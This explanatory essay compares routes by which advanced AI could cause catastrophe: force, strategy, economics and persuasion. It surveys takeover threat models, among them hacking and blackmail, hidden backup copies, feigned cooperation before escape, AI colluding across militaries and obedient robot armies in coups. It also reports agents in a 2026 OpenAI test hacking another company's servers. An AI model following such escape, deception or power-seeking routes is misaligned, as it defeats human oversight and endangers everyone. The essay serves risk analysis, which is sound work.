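# How advanced AI could cause catastrophe: physical force compared with strategic, economic and informational dominance

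## What the question is and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe by commanding weapons and robots. AI systems might also become so much better than people at planning, science, business, politics and persuasion that people lose control of events without a battle. Researchers disagree about which route is more dangerous. The answer affects policy because a ban on autonomous weapons, for instance, would do little about a system that uses money or persuasion instead of force.

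An AI would not need robots to seize control, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls the belief that it would a "major misconception" in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*. The popular image of an AI takeover is an army of robots. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", manufactured servants slaughter most of humanity, and the *Terminator* films later presented much the same picture. Without robots, a system can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to convince millions of others to fight for them. In the 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that we should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies, just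 as we should if a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Ord's example of the conquerors suggests that an AI could do without an army of its own, but it doesn't show that no army would be needed. The conquerors' words worked because armies acted on them, so physical force still decided the outcome.

As of late 2026, AI systems outperform people at a growing range of intellectual tasks. Developers also build them into agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents unexpectedly found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers. No AI system has come close to controlling a country.

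### Kinds of power

In this debate, power is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different aims. *Physical force* is the ability to kill, injure, confine or coerce people directly, through weapons, robots or soldiers. A police officer who handcuffs a suspect is using it. *Strategic dominance* is the lasting ability to defeat all rivals through better planning, science and politics. A chess program on an ordinary phone has something like it at chess, since it will beat its owner however often they play. *Economic dominance* is control of so much production and wealth that others depend on whoever holds it, as the residents of a one-factory town depend on the factory's owner. *Informational dominance* is control over what people know and believe, through persuasion, surveillance or access to computer systems. Navigation apps have a little of this, since millions of drivers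 take the recommended road and few check it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides the subject differently, into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic and narrative power both concern what people know and believe. Authority is harder to place, and it matters because people can give it to an AI system that has neither bought nor seized it. An agency does this when it lets software approve or refuse benefit claims.

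Strategic dominance has no obvious place on that list, perhaps because skill at planning is not a holding in the way that money and weapons are. The gap between skill and power is a central theme of Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who write effective power as a function:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. The definition gives no formula for F and doesn't require every input to be high. The notation is mainly a warning against inferring P from c alone. A highly capable model in a sealed test environment may have very little power, while a mediocre one that controls a payments network could have a good deal. Much of the dispute about pathways is about how easily a system with a very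 high c could obtain the other inputs.

### Who might act, and why an AI would seek power

Catastrophe could come from an AI, from people using AI, or from many decisions that nobody coordinates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks partly by whether people, AI systems or a combination of them cause the harm. It also separates cases with a single responsible agent from those where many agents interact and nobody can trace the harm to one of them. A *misaligned AI*, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might act against everyone. A person or state might also cause harm with AI that works exactly as instructed. If a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters, this is usually called an *AI-enabled coup*. In *gradual disempowerment*, firms and governments hand over one task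 after another to AI for sensible reasons, until people have little influence left. These cases need different remedies. For example, making AI perfectly obedient to its user would remove the danger from a misaligned AI but would help someone planning a coup.

An AI that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal has a reason to seek power, because money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, and it requires neither malice nor consciousness.

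An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The claim that a wide range of agents will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals, and the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger. The argument for catastrophe depends on this last claim, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish it.

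Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand moral limits well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how models act, because a model can describe a limit in conversation and still overstep it during a task, as the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 suggests. But breaking into one company's servers is very far from pursuing control of the world, and Thorstad's objection is about that difference.

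*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry for a different reason. It describes a selection process in which AI systems that do not prioritise gathering power lose influence to those that do. Thorstad's bank example does not count against this argument, because a few power-seeking systems would be enough to start the process. But the argument applies only if AI systems already compete for influence.

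### Takeover and disempowerment

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the world and people cannot reverse this. *Disempowerment* means that people lose effective influence over their collective future, whether or not anyone is killed. Policy writers often say "loss of control" instead, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the two ideas as similar.

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the inference from AI gaining power to people losing it confuses two meanings of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone who holds illegitimate power over others disempowers them by definition, but one party's power-to can grow without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes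 healthier. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AI systems to seek power-to, but a further argument is needed to show that this would disempower people.

Bales finds two such connections. An AI might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Or it might acquire or use resources in ways that leave too little for people, without trying to control anyone.

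The argument from control has two difficulties. First, the AI's capabilities must fall within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that human labour is still useful or human resistance is still a threat. A system far above that zone would have little reason to control people. Second, the argument is simplest if force works better than trade, and it may not. Nations often buy what other nations produce because war harms even the victor. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from other AI systems on the human side, so it might prefer to trade. It could still gain power over people through economic pressure and manipulation, but the case for disempowerment then needs extra steps.

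The argument from resources depends on *broadly-scoped* goals, which apply over long periods and large scales. It does not need the Goldilocks zone. A stock-trading system asked for advice on one trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more.

What people would lose also varies. Bales uses *domination* for illegitimate AI power over people, *incapacitation* for the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, and *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. These can occur separately. If humanity kept most of Earth's resources and lived well while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, people would be disenfranchised but largely not dominated or incapacitated. Bales concludes that the most radical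 forms of disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### Three endpoints

A catastrophe need not be permanent. Chin takes catastrophic risk to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and existential risk to be the part of it that threatens humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes:

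- *Extinction*: no living human remains.
- *Irreversible collapse*: people may survive, but the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation is gone for good.
- *Permanent disempowerment*: people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course, along with any realistic means of regaining it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives essentially the same three.

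Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another, because each needs its own mechanism. Human populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked every global institution would cause extinction only if something also killed the survivors. An argument for irreversible collapse must include a reason the survivors could never rebuild, and a long delay in recovery is not enough. Disempowerment may involve no deaths, but it must be permanent. People constantly delegate decisions and take them back, so growing reliance on AI is weak evidence of disempowerment without an explanation of why people could no longer reclaim those decisions. A finding that AI helps with the design of pathogens is therefore relevant to mass death but has little bearing on whether a parliament could reclaim decisions it had delegated.

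The distinction can be put in terms of probability. Let C be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Following Sienicki and Sienicki,

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints given that the catastrophe has happened. An estimate of the chance of an AI-driven war supplies a value for P(C) and says nothing about Q. It also omits the final term, which covers permanent disempowerment that arrives without any disaster.

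Writers can disagree about the role of physical force without noticing that they have different endpoints in mind. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he excludes subtle manipulation. Under that definition, force plays a part in every successful takeover, however the AI acquired it. Someone concerned with permanent disempowerment has no reason to accept that force is always involved.

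### Stages and questions

A *pathway* is a chain of steps from what an AI system can do to large-scale harm. Pathways are easier to compare when each is divided into three stages: gaining a means of power, using it against resistance, and keeping it.

The route Ord sketches in Nautilus goes through all of these stages. An AI gains a means of power by taking over millions of insecure computers, using them to steal money, and paying or blackmailing people to help. It overcomes resistance by, for example, manipulating the leaders of major powers or having its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction. Thousands of hidden backup copies make it very hard to remove. Ord notes that human hackers and criminals have already done everything in the first part of this route. That is good evidence that such resources can be obtained, but no evidence about the later stages, since no criminal network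 has subdued the world's governments. Hidden copies are also not enough to keep power, because somebody or something must keep running the power stations.

Gradual disempowerment fits the scheme less well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which authority passes to AI, human agency erodes and the means of restoring it disappear. People may hardly resist, so the argument depends mostly on the last stage, which is whether they could reverse the arrangement once they wanted to.

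"Which pathway is most dangerous?" can mean at least three things: which pathway could open first, which one is needed to complete a takeover, or which one deserves work first. The answers can easily differ. AI might become able to persuade or defraud people on a large scale years before robots can maintain a power grid. Informational dominance would then come first, but a takeover by AI alone would still have to wait for the robots. Priorities also depend on how much good the work would do and how long it takes. If a treaty on autonomous weapons needs ten years of negotiation, there is a case for starting now, even for someone who expects the first serious danger to come from persuasion.

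## The case that better strategy and science would be enough

Some researchers expect that an AI with a large enough lead in thinking could obtain everything else it needed, including money, followers and weapons. In terms of Sienicki and Sienicki's function, a very high c would soon raise the other inputs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the best-known version of this view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to an intellect that far exceeds people's in practically every field.

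### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The first two columns below follow Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading guide to his chapter on them. The third gives an example of how an AI could use each ability to gain others.

| Ability | Use in a takeover | How it could lead to other abilities |
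|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | A system good at AI research could train itself to be persuasive |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It could work out which missing ability to acquire first |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | It could talk AI researchers into improving it |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | Stolen computers could run more copies, which could do more research |
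| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Surveillance would show whom to bribe or deceive |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Money buys computers and hires engineers |

An AI would therefore not need all six at the start. But some of these exchanges work only if other people allow them. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one reader imagined a trading program that acquired trillions of dollars, which its owners could use to develop more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than let one trader become so dominant. Intelligence amplification looks like a better starting point, because a system that can improve itself needs less cooperation from others.

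Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes more and more useful for improving itself. *Recursive self-improvement* begins when the AI does most of that work. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so its abilities rise very fast in an "intelligence explosion", and it may develop whichever superpowers it lacked. During *covert preparation*, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes from human control. *Overt implementation* starts once it is strong enough to stop hiding, and might begin with an attack that kills people before they can resist.

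By then the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. It could use this to become a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no opponents. People with a large lead have not always used it this way. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union. It probably had too few bombs to succeed, but its leaders were also restrained by scruples and an electorate, and an AI with a single aim might have neither.

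Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Success in the last phase then follows almost by definition, since a system that could out-plan everyone else put together would presumably beat them. On this account, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far ahead. Once all opposition has gone, Bostrom thinks, a patient singleton that took care to avoid extinction would need no more than human intelligence to spread eventually across much of the reachable universe.

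The main evidence that intelligence brings power is our own species. Ord points out in Nautilus that humanity began with fewer than a million individuals and now has decisive control over the future, and Bostrom traces this to a fairly small mental advantage over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. People 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but no cities, so much of our power must come from knowledge that earlier generations built up. This weakens the inference from individual intelligence to power, but it weakens the conclusion about AI less, because a language model starts with much of that knowledge and can run as many copies that share what they find.

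### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because they perform better, but developers cannot choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares think these goals are very unlikely to match human values. In their account, the system would seek the resources people live on, though not out of hatred, and people would lose the conflict.

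They compare this last claim to chess. Someone who sits down against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be confident of losing without knowing how. Anyone who could predict all its moves would be able to play as well as it does. Chess ratings put numbers on this. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in one game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

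In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives Stockfish 14 a rating of about 3549 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2853. At those ratings, Carlsen's expected score is about 1.8 points from a hundred games, though titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large.

The forecast works in chess because both sides start with the same pieces and can see the whole board, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the pieces. Chess also involves no chance. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that in an uncertain world, greater intelligence might show only on average over a long time. A much cleverer person would still struggle to beat a meteorologist at forecasting the weather a year ahead. But an AI seeking power could revise its plan as events unfolded, which needs far less foresight than a forecast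 that is never updated.

Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the hope that machines must have some compensating weakness. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, on the book's website, they imagine dodos telling themselves that big human brains must have a fatal flaw that would let strong beaks win. They add that an army with machine guns usually beats one without. The dodo example suits their purpose better, since an army needs factories as well as cleverness to get machine guns.

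The book illustrates its argument with a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. While working on hard mathematical problems for Galvanic, Sable plans its escape. Once out, it gathers money and human helpers and eventually causes a pandemic that comes in waves. The survivors replace the dead with AI and robots, which makes Sable less dependent on people. Sable later becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs humans.

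Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as one of many routes to the same end, not as a forecast. They write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they made the story especially slow and easy to follow, and that they think a sudden leap to superintelligence is also plausible. Closing one route would not help for long. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that if the world locked down the internet and its DNA laboratories, a superintelligence could start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory.

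How much an attacker gains from having many routes depends on whether the routes fail independently. If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 89 percent. But if all ten require the AI to stay hidden for two years, and it has only a 30 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 30 percent. Even plans as different as founding a religion and building a laboratory both take time and human cooperation, so they could fail for the same reason.

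Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is more concerned about the science a superintelligence could make possible than about it escaping human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system could lead to catastrophe if it gave enough people the means to cause one.

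### Words, allies and the conquest of Mexico

Ord's argument from the conquerors requires an AI that can entice or coerce people into fighting for it, but no new science. He treats the route he sketches as a lower bound, because a more capable system might find a better one. With its stolen money and human helpers, the AI would be about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld, and would still have to become much more powerful.

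Taking power requires more than skill with words, since many eloquent people have wanted power and very few have ruled empires. Hitler and Stalin also rose inside parties and states that already existed. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas are a closer comparison for AI, because they arrived as outsiders with a few hundred men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology, even if it started with only a tiny share of the world's power.

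Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On his way to the capital, Cortés fought the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the empire for decades, and then allied with them. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital and was later taken prisoner by him. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own came to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs then drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The city fell that August.

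Kokotajlo attributes Cortés's success to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and the training to use it would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests, while the Aztecs had never dealt with such an invader.

Alliances were clearly indispensable to Cortés. By the final assault, only about one soldier in a hundred on his side was Spanish. The Tlaxcaltecs also supplied food, refuge and knowledge of the terrain, as the archaeologist David Carballo describes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). It is less clear how much of this Cortés planned. The Tlaxcaltecs wanted to bring down a rival, and they expected the victor to follow local custom by collecting tribute and otherwise leaving them alone.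 According to SuperSummary's account of his work, the historian Matthew Restall argues that Cortés took credit for a strategy that was really the Tlaxcaltecs'. Cortés also made serious misjudgements. HistoryNet recounts that he attacked a small Tlaxcaltec party there to test his intentions and overrated his Totonac allies as fighters.

Cortés may have largely invented even the boldest part of the story, in which he rules the empire for months through a captive Moctezuma. The historian Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés had a legal reason to claim an early surrender. She finds better evidence for an arrest in April 1520, when the rival Spanish force had arrived and Cortés had little left to lose.

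Townsend thinks that technology decided the outcome. Steel armour stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout of the enemy. In the campaign after the retreat, Cortés fought numerous battles over several weeks before he lost a man. Spanish arms also help explain why his allies stayed with him. He burned more than ten Tlaxcaltec villages before the Tlaxcaltecs sued for peace, and Townsend argues that native leaders understood the long-term importance of Spain's ships. She thinks another expedition would soon have succeeded if Cortés had failed.

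Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the advantage of armour. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth and that they were nearly annihilated several times. But his thought experiment about the 500 local warriors with Spanish swords leaves out the ships. Without Spain's support, the warriors could not have counted on reinforcements from overseas.

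Smallpox arrived with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés and reached Tenochtitlan within five months, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate that this first epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* even credits smallpox, more than any Spanish strategy, with the fall of Tenochtitlan.

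Kokotajlo replies that the disease also struck Cortés's native allies, and that a huge army still defended the city at the end. This is a fair point about the siege, but the Spaniards were largely immune, so the epidemic strengthened them relative to everyone else. His better evidence comes from the Indian Ocean, where Afonso de Albuquerque seized a chain of strategic ports for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Albuquerque had no help from plague, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons. But he had better ships, and he was trying to hold ports rather than whole empires.

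Cortés's conquest of Mexico is good evidence that a small party can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, because it can recruit allies. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle and people obey whoever they expect others to obey. He imagines an AI takeover as a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers who turn out to be in charge afterwards. The conquest is much weaker evidence that thinking alone is enough, because Cortés brought steel, horses and ships that his enemies could not copy in time. An AI would have to acquire something equivalent.

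It is also hard to say how often such attempts succeed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects many more cases, from the Norman conquest of England to the East India Company's rule in India, but nearly all are successes. Kokotajlo estimates that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes.

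### Ordinary weapons and a scarce strategist

An AI may not need a technology that nobody else has. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons would be enough to kill people on a vast scale, and that all that is missing is a strategist able to combine them in a coup against humanity. The title contrasts Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, with Stuxnet, a real computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and showed the technicians false readings. The essay compares our position with that of chimpanzees. People have killed about 80 percent of them in a century, largely through habitat loss, poaching and disease, without superweapons and despite laws against killing them.

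In the essay's scenario, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it does not fully understand. The adviser supplies a stream of technical advances and secretly installs copies of itself in competitors' systems, so that apparently rival AIs all serve the same aims. It persuades one company to build robots, which spread because they are profitable, and it may also provoke a war so that countries feel they must automate or lose. Eventually the information that human experts rely on is false. The AI then controls most of the weapons and can use them.

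The essay argues persuasively that such an AI would not need exotic inventions, but it is less persuasive about how the AI would reach that position. One commenter objects that the danger comes from the robot factories, drones and laboratories, so governments could regulate those instead of intelligence. The commenter also doubts that one AI would control everything, since other AIs might stop it. The essay already addresses this second objection by suggesting that the AIs might collude even if none hacked the others, because they could make more credible promises to one another than to people.

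Even on this account, the AI would have to automate the economy before killing people, or it would be left with power stations and mines that nobody could run. Automating the economy would be harder than the killing. The AI's main strategic task would therefore be to get people to build their own replacements. This would take longer than the word "coup" suggests, and most of it would happen in public.

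### Speed, secrecy and the size of the lead

Whether one system could get far enough ahead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leading project's capabilities double every T months and its nearest rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

R = 2^(L/T)

A developer with a six-month lead would be 64 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if they double every year. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into a very large one. This ratio measures capability, not power, and laboratories and factories may not speed up as quickly as software.

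Speed also makes secrecy easier, because a shorter period of covert preparation gives the AI's opponents fewer chances to notice it while it is still weaker than they are. Deceiving people inside one company for a few days is much easier than deceiving several governments for years. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that it is too late once a superhumanly intelligent AI with alien preferences has escaped. That would be right if the escaped system could soon do without people. But if it depended on them for electricity and new chips, discovering it could still allow them to defeat it.

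Kokotajlo thinks that an AI only somewhat better than its rivals could win, much as Cortés did, but it would need human allies, divided opponents and perhaps a crisis to exploit. An AI far ahead of every competitor would depend less on these. In the Sable story, only one AI reaches Sable's level. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice in *Part II* of their online resources, partly on grounds of realism. If several companies had comparable systems that did not collude, the people resisting a takeover would have advice nearly as good as the attacker's.

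## The case that control of armed force decides the outcome

An AI's opponents may still be able to send soldiers to its data centres, however well it plans. Some researchers conclude that whoever can defeat everyone else by force will control the future, whether they gained that power through cleverness, numbers, money or a government contract. Karnofsky's main concern is misaligned AI, while others worry more about a president, general or chief executive with an army of obedient machines.

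### Outnumbering humanity

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could literally defeat humanity, leaving aside why they would attack. He supposes that people keep building systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could win without any of Bostrom's superpowers, even if each were only as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, because their advantage would be their numbers.

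The numbers come from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Once training is over, the same computers can run copies of the system. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train and run an AI capable of transforming the economy. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation.

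- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years. Running one copy for that long takes as much computation as running 300 million copies for one year, so whoever trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky compares the number of copies to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion, and 317 million copies would be about 6 percent.

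The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times the report's forecast of the computation available in 2036. Replacing just one of his figures with the report's would reduce the number of copies to about 32 million. He notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give a higher total than his, though at a later date.

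The number of copies that could run at the same time also depends on how long the training took. Computers that perform C operations over a training period of D seconds can manage C/D operations per second. If each copy needs r operations per second, they can run

N = C / (r × D)

copies at once. With Karnofsky's figures, N is 317 million if training took a year and about 1.3 billion if it took three months, provided the computers run copies as efficiently as they train them.

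Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. He thinks they might eventually have a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

To become a military threat, the AIs would also need somewhere safe to operate, because people could otherwise attack or switch off the few sites that held most of the servers. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". The AIs could win over human allies with lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and these allies could buy the property in their own names. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and pretend to be doing the company's work. If AIs already operated large numbers of drones, they might be able to defend a piece of territory openly or make a deal with a government.

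A headquarters could then pay for more computers and factories. Outsiders might notice it gathering resources but not realise how dangerous it was. It might soon be able to do enough damage to deter attack, which is how many small countries protect themselves today. It would attack once it had overwhelming military equipment, could disable or control most other people's equipment, or had developed an extremely powerful weapon. AIs elsewhere would join in, including some that people were relying on for help.

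Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can rent enough computers can run many AIs, so a single escaped system could recruit a few people to rent servers for it, and the result might look like an ordinary trading firm. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He thinks AIs could behave like people under a hated government, who often avoid hopeless revolts and then rise up quickly when they see a real chance of winning.

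The estimate is a good answer to the view that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, since hundreds of millions of tireless experts would be formidable even if none was a genius. The argument is much less developed on how the AIs would win once they had a headquarters. Karnofsky says that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown, but its servers and factories would at first depend on people.

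Greater numbers also help the AIs only if they are on the same side. Critics suggest that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with people, which follows from his starting assumption that the AIs coordinate. If half of the 300 million copies defended people, the numerical advantage would largely disappear.

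### Weapons that AI would not have to seize

Building an arsenal in secret is probably the hardest part of Karnofsky's route. Khursheed and TurnTrout argue in the LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) that this step may be unnecessary, because armed forces are giving AI the means that it had to seize in earlier scenarios.

An AI that already controlled a country's combat drones would not have to recruit helpers, buy land or hide a factory, and the armed forces would maintain the weapons for it. It would mainly have to wait, which also makes the danger hard to test for. Testers can find out how a system behaves when an attack on its owners would fail, but they would find it much harder to show convincingly how it would behave if the attack would succeed.

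*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a post by Cotra about OpenAI's runaway agents. Cotra imagines AI agents taking over more and more work at an AI company, until a rogue group of them controls how the company develops its future systems. If governments and armed forces depend on those systems by then, the group could seize "hard power".

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that rival armies might not protect people from each other's AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different aims. Each would have more to gain from a deal with the other than from serving people whose aims it did not share. But they would need a way to trust each other, and either might do better by betraying the other and winning the war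 outright.

This argument depends on how much control armed forces hand over to AI. Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US Army, doubts they will hand over enough, since people still pilot most drones and crews have to launch them. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original rules for autonomous weapons, argues in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that competition could push people out of decisions even if commanders would rather keep them involved.

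### Soldiers who cannot refuse

An army of AI systems could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its commander wanted. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the leaders of a coup had tanks in the streets, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The report is about systems much more capable than those of 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. With such systems, one person could in principle command an army without persuading anyone to follow them.

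Refusing an order can be useful even when someone else carries it out. One of Forethought's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire him. A third official obeyed, but the resignations caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

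A simple calculation shows how much automation could change. Suppose that a coup needs 20 commanders, and that each of them has a 90 percent chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do so is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. If 20 copies of the same AI system commanded the units, they would probably all make the same decision, and the chance would be close to 90 percent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent. Forethought also points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Still, with AI commanders, much would depend on the few people who decide how to train the system. If they trained it well, it could be a better safeguard than human soldiers, because every copy would refuse.

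Forethought describes three ways in which the check could fail. The simplest is open loyalty to a leader, which could develop before anyone plans a coup:

1. Tension with a rival country leads officials to replace soldiers with robots in a hurry.
2. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief.
3. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first.
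4. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

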